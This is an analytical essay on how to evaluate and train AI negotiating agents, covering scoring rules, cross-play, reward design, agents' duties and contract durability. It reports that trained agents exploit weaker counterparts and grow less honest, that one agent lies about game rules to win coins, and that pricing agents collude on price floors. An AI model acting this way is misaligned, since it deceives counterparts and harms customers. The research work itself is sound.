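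*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that more capable agents raised the joint gain and also took more from weaker agents. It found that play changes from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models. The treaty game was less sensitive to differences in capability than the other two games, and extra reasoning did not reliably improve results. When the sides' interests conflicted strongly, more capability did not always produce a better result.

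The weaker side benefits only if the larger joint gain outweighs its smaller share. Suppose B gets 50% of a joint gain of 55 points, or 27.5 points, and a better agent for S then raises the joint gain to 85. B is better off only if it gets more than about 32% of the new total. At 30%, B gains 25.5 points, 2 less than before, although a score based on joint gain would show a large improvement.

A loss that is a small percentage of the price can be a large share of the weaker side's gain. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail negotiations than buyers in evenly matched pairs. If a buyer would pay at most $1,000 and an evenly matched agent would get a price of $950, the buyer gains $50. Paying 2% more adds $19 to the price, which is 38% of that gain.

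However, general capability does not reliably predict which agent will win a particular match. When the buyer's agent in the supply-chain experiments changed from GPT-5.2 to the weaker GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5.2 still selling, the buyer's share fell only from 37.9% to 35.2%. In matches between models from different providers, the highly capable Qwen model was the weakest seller. Swapping buyer and seller roles in these matches moved the division by 7 to 18 percentage points, about as much as the roughly 17 points from swapping roles between two models from the same provider. These findings are compatible with a general trend across 30 models, because the bargaining habits of a provider's models can easily outweigh a modest difference in capability.

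### Ratings that depend on who else entered

A cross-play average also depends on the pool of opponents. The next table uses invented numbers to show each agent's average gain over both roles in the buyer and supplier case. Two flexible agents always find the best combination and divide the gain evenly, while two firm agents fail to agree more than half the time.

| | Against a firm agent | Against a flexible agent |
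|---|---|---|
| Firm agent | 20 | 57.5 |
| Flexible agent | 27.5 | 42.5 |

If the pool contains equal numbers of firm and flexible agents, the firm agent averages 38.75 and the flexible one 35. If 80% of the opponents are firm, the flexible agent leads by 30.5 to 27.5. The evaluator can therefore change which agent wins by entering more copies of one, without changing either agent.

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, address this by treating the choice of agent as a game in which each principal picks an agent to send. They estimate the payoffs from negotiations between the agents, then look for an equilibrium, a mix of agents in which no principal could do better by choosing differently. In the invented table, the mix is in equilibrium when two-thirds of the agents are firm, because both kinds then average 32.5 points.

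They assess the agents by regret, welfare and envy-freeness. Regret is how much more a principal could have gained by sending the best available agent. If every counterpart is flexible, a flexible agent's regret is 15 points, because a firm agent would have gained 57.5 instead of 42.5. Welfare, the total gain, is 85 points per negotiation when everyone is flexible but only 65 in equilibrium, so a market can settle on agents that leave principals worse off as a group even though each principal has chosen sensibly. Envy-freeness suits their task of dividing items that each side values differently.

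Among nine versions of language models and several simpler agents, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best balance of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. All of these models are old now, so the method is more useful than the ranking. The method's main limitation is that its equilibrium covers only the agents tested, so a new agent that exploits the current mix could change every score.

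### A counterpart with known limits

If the evaluator writes the counterpart herself, every agent faces the same opposition and she knows the best possible result. The most developed example is *TERMS-Bench*, a set of price negotiations by Zhang and colleagues in which every tested agent plays the same episodes. Each counterpart has a hidden type, which consists of its price limit, urgency and stance. Its offers follow fixed rules based on that type, with some randomness.

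The simulator has six families of counterparts. Four of them combine two choices: whether offers depend mainly on the agent's recent behaviour or on the counterpart's hidden limits, and whether the counterpart's wording reveals its stance. The other two make noisy offers or apply hardball pressure. If an agent does well when the wording is informative and badly when it isn't, it probably relies on wording and makes poor use of prices.

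She can then find the cause of an agent's shortfall by replaying the same episodes with the two kinds of extra information described earlier, the exact probabilities for the counterpart's type and the type itself. If U is the average result, the shortfall from the best strategy splits into three parts:

U(best) − U(agent) = [U(probabilities) − U(agent)] + [U(type) − U(probabilities)] + [U(best) − U(type)]

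The first bracket is the loss from poor inference, the second is the loss from facts that even perfect inference would have left uncertain, and the last is the loss from failing to act well on correct information. Suppose an agent scores 50 unaided, 55 when given the probabilities and 75 when told the true type, while the best strategy scores 80. Of the 30 missing points, 5 come from poor inference, 20 from uncertainty and 5 from poor use of the correct information.

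By this test, Claude Opus 4.7's shortfall came almost entirely from uncertainty, while GPT-4o-mini's came mostly from failing to use correct information. Cross play could not have separated these causes, because the evaluator doesn't know how another language model would have responded to an offer the agent never made.

This precision applies only to the simulator. The best strategy is the one that does best against those rules, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim it would do best against people. A company might also tune an agent to the six families without making it better at negotiating with a real supplier.

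A scripted counterpart that never accepts a loss also can't show whether an agent pushes others into harmful deals. The 15,000-negotiation tournament included 200 listings on which no price suited both sides. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit on 11.5% of them, or 23 times. Its rate across all five buyers was 2.3%, or 23 times in 1,000 negotiations, so all its harmful sales were to o3. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives 19 harmful sales, also all to o3.

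An evaluator who had tested GPT-4.1 against only the other four buyers would have recorded a perfect result. GPT-4.1 was still responsible for checking the price against its own limit, but it failed under only one kind of pressure. Evaluators should therefore report how often an agent accepts a harmful deal and how often its counterparts do, with both rates broken down by opponent. On these listings, o3 harmed its own side as a buyer in 0.1% of its negotiations and harmed the seller in 5%.

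### People as counterparts

People are the relevant test when an agent will negotiate with people, and they may respond in ways that neither a program nor a model does. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four language models and found that people adapted smoothly to the situation and worked out the other side's position. The models tended to fix on extreme prices within the zone of possible agreement, whatever their bargaining power. An agent that does well against such models could do much worse against someone who notices what it is doing, or who simply walks away, as many people did from the strongest agent in *Deal or No Deal?*

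PieArena set GPT-5 against MBA students at the end of their negotiation course. When they negotiated only the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%, averaged over 68 completed deals. The difference was statistically significant, and PieArena balanced who spoke first, so speaking order doesn't explain it. But GPT-5 always bought and the students always sold. Without negotiations in which they swapped roles, we can't tell how much of GPT-5's lead came from being the buyer.

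PieArena also balanced the roles in a job negotiation with seven issues. GPT-5 had the extra planning prompts, and the students had just been coached on this kind of case. The students took 53.8% of the joint gain across 40 deals, which was not significantly different from half. PieArena presents this as evidence that trained people do not reliably beat the model. That seems fair, but a test on 40 deals could have missed a real student advantage of several points. Both comparisons also leave out negotiations that ended without a deal.

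A result against human counterparts is also hard to use as a fixed standard, since the next group of students may negotiate better or worse. An evaluator comparing several agents would need to assign people to them at random, and even then she would be measuring only how the agents do against that group.

### Does the model matter more than the instructions?

Even after holding the counterpart and role constant, an evaluator may not know whether a good result came from the model or its prompt. The evidence on this seems to conflict. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* attributes 90% of the variation its design produced in the division of surplus to the patience settings in the agents' prompts. But in Anthropic's Project Swap, changing the model had about six times the effect of telling agents to be ruthless. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that participants'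 instructions barely mattered in Project Deal either.

Most of this conflict probably comes from using the word "instructions" for two different things. Patience in the supply-chain prompts is a number, the fraction of a deal's value that a side keeps if agreement slips by one round. The standard theory of bargaining by alternating offers, due to Rubinstein (1982), predicts that such numbers will matter a great deal. If the side that proposes first keeps a fraction δ1 each round and the other keeps δ2, and neither has private information, the first proposer should get

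(1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

Suppose S keeps 90% of the value each round and B keeps 40%. S should then get 94% of the surplus if it proposes first and 84% if B does. If the two rates are swapped, S should get 16% or 6%. An agent that ignored these rates would be negotiating badly. Changing the rates is more like changing B's outside option than like telling B's agent to be tough, because an instruction to be tough leaves both sides' payoffs unchanged.

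The supply-chain prompts also told each agent how patient both sides were supposed to be. The researchers point out that a principal can have its agent state any level of patience, even if delay hurts the principal more than that level implies. But the counterpart in the experiment had no reason to doubt the number. In a real market, B's agent could refuse to believe S's agent's claim to be in no hurry, so a prompt that only one side sees may have a much smaller effect.

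The 90% figure also depends on what the researchers varied and by how much. They used a Shapley decomposition, which averages how much each factor adds to the explanation over every order of adding the factors. The model's capability, the buyer's type of demand and who proposed first together explain the remaining 10%. The researchers don't list the provider as a factor, although the average buyer's share differed by 30 points between OpenAI and Qwen, so the figure doesn't compare prompts with everything about the model. A narrower range of patience would have lowered the figure. If patience contributes 90 units of variance and everything else 10, halving the range of patience cuts its contribution to 22.5 units, or 69% of the new total.

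When the researchers removed discounting from the prompts, the models' rankings on division stayed the same, so the provider differences don't depend on the patience settings. But restricting agents to numerical offers raised the buyer's share in GPT-5-mini's mirror play from 41.9% to 51.3%.

Instructions had less opportunity to affect outcomes in Anthropic's markets. Project Swap had no prices for a ruthless agent to push up. Project Deal had prices, but participants chose their own instructions, while Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed runs. People who asked for an aggressive agent may have differed from the others in what they were selling or hoped to get for it.

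The Decoder also reports Anthropic's explanation that aggressive sellers got higher prices only because they opened higher. If the instruction made the agents open higher, that is how it worked, and adjusting for the opening price would hide its effect. But the instruction may have done little if the sellers had already named higher prices in their interviews. An instruction that reliably makes an agent open high could well matter, because opening high was the most distinctive habit of o3, the best seller in the 15,000-negotiation tournament. It started at about three times its cost, while the others started at about twice theirs.

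The two bodies of work agree more closely about models. Anthropic found that a more powerful model took more than a cheaper one from the same provider, and the supply-chain study found the same pattern. They differ mainly when the agents come from different providers, which Anthropic's markets didn't test. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the competition mentioned earlier, in which entrants designed the agents' prompts for more than 180,000 negotiations. The competition is good evidence on which prompts work, but it wasn't designed to compare the effect of a prompt with that of a model.

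One experiment could do both. The evaluator would give S's agent a strong or weak model, a plain or ruthless instruction, and a low or high stated cost of delay, and run all eight combinations against the same set of counterparts. She would then repeat them with the tested agent representing B. In half of the runs, the counterpart would also see the stated cost of delay. If patience matters mainly because both sides know about it, its effect should largely disappear in the runs where the counterpart can't see that cost.

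## Rewarding one agent's gains without penalising the other

After tracing a result to one agent, the evaluator needs a formula for scoring it, called the scoring rule. If a company trains an agent on the scores, the rule also shapes how the agent behaves, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

### Scoring the buyer's agent

Suppose she is scoring the buyer's (B's) agent, and the supplier (S) accepts any deal that doesn't harm it. B's agent can then get whichever of those deals scores highest.

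| Rule for scoring B's agent | Highest-scoring deal | B's gain | S's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain | fast, long, 0 | 55 | 30 | 85 |
| Own gain minus the other side's | fast, short, 20 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Joint gain | fast, long, any price | 15 to 55 | 30 to 70 | 85 |
| Own gain plus half the other side's | fast, long, 0 | 55 | 30 | 85 |
| Own gain plus twice the other side's | fast, long, 40 | 15 | 70 | 85 |
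| Nash product | fast, long, 12.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 85 |
| Own gain, with a floor of 40 for the other side | fast, long, 10 | 45 | 40 | 85 |

An agent trained on its own gain learns to look for good trades, because B can't reach 55 without giving S the long contract. It also learns to take as much of the joint gain as S will accept. S keeps 30 points here only because the price can't go below zero. If S could pay B to sign, the price would fall to −30 and B would take all 85.

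The own-gain rule also relies on S's agent to protect S. If S's agent will sign anything, B's agent scores highest with fast delivery, a short contract and a price of 0. This deal gives B 65 points and leaves S 20 points worse off than with no deal. Compared with before, B gets 10 more points and S gets 50 fewer.

Subtracting the other side's gain makes B's agent destructive even when S's agent is careful. Fast delivery and a long contract at a price of 0 give B 55 points and S 30, so B's agent scores only 25. If it switches to a short contract at a price of 20, B gets 45 points and S gets none, so its score rises to 45 even though the joint gain falls from 85 to 45. A rating based on the two sides' shares, such as PieArena's, would also favour the short contract, since B gets all of the 45 points instead of 65% of the 85.

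An agent scored on joint gain learns to find fast delivery and a long contract, but it isn't rewarded for getting a better price. When S's agent asks for 40, B's agent can agree at once and still get full marks, although B gets 15 points instead of a possible 55.

A natural compromise is to give the other side's gain a weight, w. With fast delivery and a long contract, the score is

(55 − p) + w(30 + p) = 55 + 30w − (1 − w)p

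Each point of price lowers the score if w is below 1 and raises it if w is above 1, so the best price is 0 in the first case and 40 in the second. No weight makes the agent aim for a price in between, and an evaluator who raises w from 0.3 to 0.9 to get a fairer division will see no change. If w is above 4, the agent would agree to slow delivery and a long contract at a price of 40, which leaves its own principal 25 points worse off than no deal.

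A small weight can still prevent harm. Against an S agent that signs anything, the harmful deal scores 65 − 20w, while a deal with fast delivery, a long contract and a price of 0 scores 55 + 30w. The second deal scores higher once w exceeds 0.2, which is B's 10-point gain from the harm divided by S's 50-point loss. If B gained more relative to S's loss, the weight would have to be larger, so the evaluator can't choose one weight that prevents harm in every negotiation.

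An agent rewarded on the Nash product learns to aim for an equal division, but the product is a poor measure of how well the agent served B. Prices of 0 and 25 both give a product of 1,650, although B gains 55 at a price of 0 and only 30 at 25.

With a floor, the agent's score is B's gain as long as S gains at least 40. The agent still earns a point for each point it wins for B beyond that, so the rule continues to reward skill. The evaluator has to set the floor with some care:

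- If both agents have a floor of 40 for the other side, the price has to be between 10 and 15. If both floors are above 42.5, no deal satisfies them.
- If the best possible deal were worth only 30 in total, a floor of 40 would make the agent reject every deal. Setting the floor as a share of the largest joint gain avoids this. Here, 40 out of 85 is 47%.
- If the evaluator deducts something for each point S falls short, the deduction has to be more than one point. At half a point, a price of 0 scores 50 and a price of 10 scores 45, so the agent would ignore the floor.

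The lowest sensible floor is zero, which forbids only harm. It would leave B's 55-point deal alone and rule out the 65-point one.

### Training agents on their own gain

In 2017, Lewis and colleagues found that training a dialogue agent to maximise its own points made it a much better negotiator than training it to imitate people, although its partner's score fell. Most recent training still uses some version of that reward. The other side's losses vary a great deal, even when the reward stays the same.

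Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four of Google's Gemma models to negotiate as sellers over contracts with seven to ten terms. The reward was the seller's own utility, scaled from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. They then tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The table compares the deals made by some of the trained sellers with those made by their untrained versions. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model, and model sizes are in billions of parameters.

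| Seller | Learning rate | Change for seller | Change for buyer | Change in joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion | standard | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12 billion | standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion | standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 12 billion | tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion | tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
| 2.3 billion | ten times | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 |

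At the standard rate, the buyer's loss equalled 88% and 93% of the two largest sellers' gains, and joint welfare did not detectably rise. At the tripled rate, the buyer's loss was about half of the seller's gain, and joint welfare rose. The 4.5-billion seller improved with no measurable loss to the buyer, while all of the 2.3-billion seller's gain came from the buyer. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, so the learning rate may not be what caused these differences. But the differences show that a company that rewards an agent for its own gain can't tell from that reward whether the agent will find better trades or simply take more from the other party.

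The reward in this study also gave −0.3 for failing to agree, which is less than the seller's reward for its worst contract. An agent trained this way never has a reason to walk away. If B's agent learned never to walk away, it would sign the deal with slow delivery, a long contract and a price of 20, even though B could do better elsewhere.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that rewarding one agent's gains directly harmed the other side. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to haggle over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. Its reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if it failed to agree. When they trained the seller against an untrained buyer whose limit it knew, the price rose by 35% or 47% of the available surplus, depending on the training algorithm. With the 47% rise, the average price exceeded the most the buyer should have paid. The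 buyer's agent was failing to protect its principal, as S's agent does in the 65-point deal, and the seller earned a higher reward by exploiting that failure.

Training also made the agents less honest. A judge model rated how truthful each agent was about its own limit, on a scale from 0 to 4. The rating fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. Yet when Miceli-Barone and colleagues compared one of their trained models with the original, the messages were almost equally bland. The trained model differed in its offers, which went beyond what the other side could afford. An evaluator who looked only for threats or obvious lies would probably miss that difference.

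They also trained one model to play both roles, with each role rewarded for its own share. Prices mostly moved in the seller's favour, although two equally skilled copies might be expected to settle near the middle. Fewer negotiations ended in a deal, which cut the total gain by up to 14% of the available surplus. Neither copy was rewarded for hurting the other, but both had learned to hold out for too much.

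*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* avoids this by training against a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1, partly because two agents that learn together can settle into degenerate play. But an agent trained against a fixed opponent may learn that opponent's habits instead of general skill. The 2.3-billion-parameter seller in the last row of the table, which had trained only against GPT buyers, got much better results against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5.

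Training an agent to maximise its own gain has clear commercial appeal. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter agent trained on economic rewards extracted more than twice as much surplus as far larger models. This result measures only the trained agent's gain, so we can't tell from it how the other side fared.

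A reward formula can also include a fair deal without encouraging fairness. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six kinds of negotiation. For negotiations over several issues, they first found a deal that was both efficient and fair, then scored the agent on an S-shaped curve that was steepest at that deal. They did this to make scores comparable between easy and hard negotiations.

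We can apply their formula to B by measuring its gain as a share of the 55 points it could hope for and using the Kalai–Smorodinsky price of 17.6 as the fair deal. With fast delivery and a long contract, B's agent would score 0.17 at a price of 35.2, 0.58 at 17.6 and 1 at 0. Cutting the price from the fair level to zero therefore raises the score about as much as cutting it from 35.2 to the fair level. The reward still always rises with the agent's own gain, as an own-gain reward does.

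### Shared rewards and reciprocity

Rewarding both agents for their joint result teaches them to cooperate. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trained agents this way on discussions of conflicting values. A judge model scored the joint result, and a failure to agree scored zero. Over training, the agreement rate rose from about 92% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. But neither agent had a principal who could lose money, so the experiment couldn't test whether agents trained this way give too much away.

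Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. In each round of their game, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins. Each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each agent sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, they split the coins in proportion to those requests. Both see the hands and requests before the next round.

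The pair does best by giving all ten coins to whoever has the winning hand. This is worth 100 points a round, or 50 each on average, since both win equally often. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each. The agent with the winning hand then gets 50 points and the other gets 5, an average of 27.5 each.

The researchers trained copies of a Qwen model on three rewards. Selfish agents received reward for their own points, and shared-reward agents for the sum of both sides' points. The third kind of agent used Advantage Alignment, a method that makes an agent reciprocate. The table shows the average points per round for the agent in each row.

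| Agent | Against selfish | Against shared-reward | Against reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Shared-reward | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Reciprocal | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Shared-reward agents scored an almost perfect 49.9 with each other but only 17.5 against selfish agents. A principal choosing between the two does better with a selfish agent whatever the other side uses, by 10 points against a selfish agent and by 0.7 against a shared-reward one. If every principal therefore chooses a selfish agent, each gets 27.5 instead of 49.9.

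The selfish agents got this result without lying. They told each other their hands and then asked for all the coins anyway. A selfish agent did learn to lie when the researchers trained it against a fixed copy of a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. It claimed, for example, that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the larger model accepted this.

Advantage Alignment changes how much credit an agent gets in training for each move. Leaving out a discount for older rounds, the credit is

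A₁ + β × A₂ × (the sum of the agent's own A₁ from earlier rounds)

A₁ is how much better the agent did than usual after the move, A₂ is the same for the other side, and β is a constant. Moves that help the other side earn extra credit if the agent has recently been doing well and lose credit if it has been doing badly. In effect, the weight w on the other side's gain rises when the other side cooperates and turns negative when it doesn't.

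This helps because, as the last column of the table shows, a principal facing a reciprocal agent does best with another reciprocal agent, so nobody gains by switching to a selfish one. Piche and colleagues also trained a new selfish agent against a fixed reciprocal one, and it learned to cooperate. But a market of selfish agents could stay that way, because a reciprocal agent gets slightly less than a selfish one against selfish opponents.

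The method isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and an attempt with a different model, Olmo3, broke down. Reciprocal agents also took some advantage of the shared-reward agents. More fundamentally, the method depends on repeated rounds, while B and S negotiate once. It might suit firms that trade every week, but it gives B's agent no way to punish a supplier it will never meet again.

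None of these experiments rewarded an agent for its own gain while setting a floor on the other side's, so the case for that rule rests on calculations like those for B and S. Training with a floor seems practical, though. The trainer has to know both sides' gains, as Piche and colleagues did, but the trained agent can negotiate without seeing the other side's.

### What an agent owes the other side

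The right rule also depends on what an agent owes the person it isn't working for. On one view, it owes its principal the best lawful deal and owes the other side only honesty and whatever else the law requires. On a second view, it also owes the other side a fair outcome. In the running example, the floor for S is zero under the first view, and B can keep 55 points. Under the second, the floor might be 40, which moves 10 points from B to S.

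The duties of human representatives mostly support the first view. An American stockbroker has to seek the best available price for the customer. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a lawyer who negotiates for a client seeks a result that is good for the client and consistent with honest dealing. The lawyer may not make false statements of material fact to the other side, but can usually bluff about the client's limit, because the official comments say that a statement about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily isn't a statement of material fact. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* compares an AI agent's task to a mandate under Article 1984 and the following articles of the French Civil Code, which doesn't allow a representative to exceed the powers the principal has given. An agent that gave away 10 of B's points without permission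 would arguably be exceeding those powers.

Hua and colleagues make a practical case for loyalty. Companies train assistants to be open, agreeable and keen to reach consensus, and the researchers found that such assistants disclose private information unprompted and give way at the first resistance. In one price negotiation, where a buyer scores 1 for capturing the whole surplus, the model scored 0.174 before further training and 0.838 after it. When an agent gives in easily, the gains go to whoever pushes harder, so the outcome is no fairer.

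Those who favour a duty of fairness can reply that the comparison with lawyers assumes both sides are competently represented. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger model did. NDTV Profit reports that Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the competition of 180,000 negotiations, warned that wealthier people and organisations could gain an even bigger advantage if the best agents remain mainly available to them. A company whose model negotiates millions of deals, often on both sides, is also closer to setting a market's rules than a lawyer, whose choices affect one client at a time.

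Defenders of loyalty would answer that the weaker side needs a better agent of its own, and that B's agent is badly placed to judge what is fair to S. A duty of fairness can reward a side for exaggerating its needs. Suppose B's agent has to leave S a gain of 40, and S claims that its outside option is worth 30 when it is really worth 20. B's agent would raise the price from 10 to 20, and B would lose 10 points because of the false claim.

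That argument is good against a high floor but much weaker against a floor of zero. An agent doesn't need to know S's exact outside option to notice that a price is below S's stated costs, or that the other agent has plainly misunderstood a term. The Trust-and-Split results also count against pure loyalty, because if all principals chose the agent that was best for them individually, they would end up with little more than half of what they could have had. But one loyal agent can't solve that problem by being generous, as the shared-reward agents' 17.5 points show, so both sides have to be bound by the same rule.

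AI companies apparently haven't settled the question either. Two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking said it was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while honouring fair outcomes, according to NDTV Profit's account of the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 2026). The company is examining what it calls "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. Realtid reports that it is also considering how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment, so it isn't clear which view it will take.

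The evidence is mixed on whether fairness leaves a principal worse off. In Project Swap, agents told to be ruthless gained only 0.02 more on average, although Clubic reports that the cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. In Vaccaro's competition, according to Realtid, warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. An agent can be warm and still ask for a low price, so a loyal agent does not need to be unpleasant.

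A floor of zero and a rule against lying about facts seem the best default. The floor takes nothing from B when S has a competent agent, and it removes the reward for exploiting an incompetent one. The rule against lying should be a condition rather than a deduction, because an agent that loses 5 points for a lie but gains 10 on the price will learn to lie. A higher floor takes something from the principal, so it should come from the principal's own instructions or from a law or marketplace rule that applies openly to both sides.

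### When both sides gain at someone else's expense

A deal can be fair to both sides and still be bad for other people. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same product. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, such sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

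Suppose two sellers pay $10 a unit. If they compete and charge $11, they sell 90 units. They sell 10 fewer for each dollar they add to the price, so if they agree on a price floor of $15, they sell 50. These numbers are invented because Anthropic's post doesn't say how far prices rose.

| | Competing at $11 | Agreed floor of $15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' total profit | $90 | $250 | +$160 |
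| Customers' total gain | $405 | $125 | −$280 |
| Everyone | $495 | $375 | −$120 |

If the two sellers divide the profit equally, each gains $80 from the agreement. Its efficiency is 100% because $15 is the price that earns them the most together, and it has the largest possible Nash product. The agreement gets the top score on every two-sided test, although it costs customers more than the sellers gain.

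Scoring each agent on its own gain wouldn't prevent this, because the agents in Anthropic's game were already maximising their own profits. Scoring each seller on its own profit minus the other's would help, even though that rule did the most damage between B and S. Both sellers would score zero under the agreement, and either could improve its score by undercutting. They would have no reason to avoid a price war, since it would hurt both equally. The rule can therefore protect customers when the two sides are competitors.

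To include customers in the score, the evaluator can treat them like the principals. A customer's gain is what the product is worth to that customer minus the price, and someone who doesn't buy gains nothing. She adds up the change for all customers and includes it in the joint gain:

total gain = first side's gain + second side's gain + change in outsiders' gains

When sales fall steadily as the price rises, the customers' loss is the price increase multiplied by the average number of units sold before and after. Here, they lose $4 × 70 = $280. The total gain is $160 − $280 = −$120, so the agreement is worse than no deal.

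Often she won't know what the product is worth to customers. She can still find a minimum for their loss by multiplying the price increase by the number of units they still buy, which is $4 times 50, or $200. This is already more than the sellers' $160 gain. The sellers gain the extra money from the remaining customers minus the profit on the lost sales, so their gain is always below this minimum if they made a profit on each unit before the agreement and lose sales because of it.

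The comparison depends on what would have happened without the agreement. Running the same agents without a private channel may be a poor baseline, because Anthropic's agents matched prices even then. If they settled at $15 on their own, the explicit agreement would appear to cost customers nothing. It would be safer to base the comparison on costs, or on simple programs that always undercut the lowest price when they can still make a profit.

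She also has to avoid giving customers too little weight. If she counted each dollar they lost as 50 cents, the agreement would score $160 − $140 = $20 and still look worthwhile. As with harm to the other side, a condition is more reliable than a small weight, so she could reject any deal whose total gain is negative. She could also flag any exchange in which competitors discuss what they will charge.

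Adding up everyone's gains and losses is better than marking a deal down for every loss to an outsider. If B buys from S, another supplier may lose a sale, and treating that loss alone as a harm would count against almost any purchase. The sum also includes B's benefit from a cheaper or better supplier. The main concern is a term that makes the two sides better off by leaving outsiders with worse choices. Suppose B and S add a clause that stops S from supplying B's competitors. B gains 30 points from the clause, S loses 10, and B's customers lose 50 through higher prices. The clause raises the joint gain from 85 to 105, but including the customers' loss brings the total down to 55, so the agents should leave it out.

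Companies that supply negotiating agents may also be responsible for this kind of harm. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) cites the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software landlords used to set rents. The department treated RealPage as a party to the coordination alongside the landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar the company from feeding its models competitors' current nonpublic data and from training them on active leases. An evaluator testing agents for competing firms should therefore check whether the agents share a supplier and whether information from one firm's negotiations reaches another's agent.

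## Testing whether the agreement lasts

An evaluator who scores the signed terms assumes that both sides will carry them out. With fast delivery, a long contract and a price of 12.5, the buyer and the supplier gain 42.5 points each. If the supplier then delivers late, its gain rises by 10 points to 52.5, and the buyer's falls by 40 to 2.5. The evaluator will have recorded a joint gain of 85, but the parties actually got 55.

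Agreements can fail after signing for several reasons, and each needs its own test.

| Cause | How it might happen between B and S | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous terms | S counts delivery time to dispatch, B to arrival | Have independent readers carry out the contract in simulation |
| Inability to perform | A port strike makes fast delivery far more expensive | Add shocks and count how often each side can still do its part |
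| A reason to cheat | S delivers late to save 10 points | Give an agent the chance to break a contract that its counterpart is keeping |
| Rejection by a principal | B never wanted a long contract | Ask both principals to ratify the terms |

The evaluator needs to identify the cause because different causes need different remedies. A late fee would deter a supplier tempted to cheat, but it wouldn't help two sides that disagreed about what "late" meant.

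### Ambiguous terms

Suppose the contract promises delivery "within five days" but doesn't say whether the goods must leave S's warehouse or reach B by then. At a price of 20 with a long contract, B expects fast delivery and a gain of 35. If S's reading prevails and the goods only have to leave the warehouse within five days, B gets slow delivery and ends up 5 points worse off than with no deal, although neither agent lied.

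To find such gaps, the evaluator can give the signed text to several independent readers who haven't seen the negotiation, have each of them carry out the agreement in simulation, and calculate both sides' gains under each reading. If the readers differed only over packaging, the gains would barely change, but in this example B's gain would change by 40 points. The readers should be people or different models, because copies of one model may all misread a term in the same way.

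Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, built a board game in which an agreement can take two forms. Two agents cross a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour to enter each one. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Before moving, they can agree on which squares each will pay for the other to enter. In one version, a judge model turns the agreement into code, and once both agents approve it, the software transfers the chips automatically. In the other, the conversation is the contract, and the judge rereads it at every turn to decide whether it covers the move.

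If agents do worse in the second version, vague wording is a likely cause. But approving the code also gives the agents another chance to notice a misunderstanding, which could explain part of the difference.

### Changed circumstances

Suppose a port strike raises S's cost of fast delivery from 10 points to 70. With a long contract and a price of 20, S would lose 10 points by delivering fast, while B would still gain 35. The joint gain would fall from 85 to 25, and S would have a good reason to abandon the deal.

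A clause allowing S to deliver late if it paid B 40 points, the amount B loses from late delivery, could have prevented much of the damage. In normal times S wouldn't use this option, because it would be paying 40 to save 10. During the strike it would pay 40 to save 70. B would still gain 35 and S would gain 20, for a joint gain of 55. A term like this, which takes effect only in certain circumstances, is called a contingency clause.

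An evaluator can test whether an agreement lasts by simulating random shocks many times and counting how often each side can still do what it promised. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) does this with ContractSim, in which language models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over 11 weeks. The customer has $200 and needs at least one pizza, one pasta and one soup in each of five delivery weeks. The caterer buys mozzarella, basil and tomatoes to make them. Payment weeks alternate with delivery weeks, and the two sides can't renegotiate.

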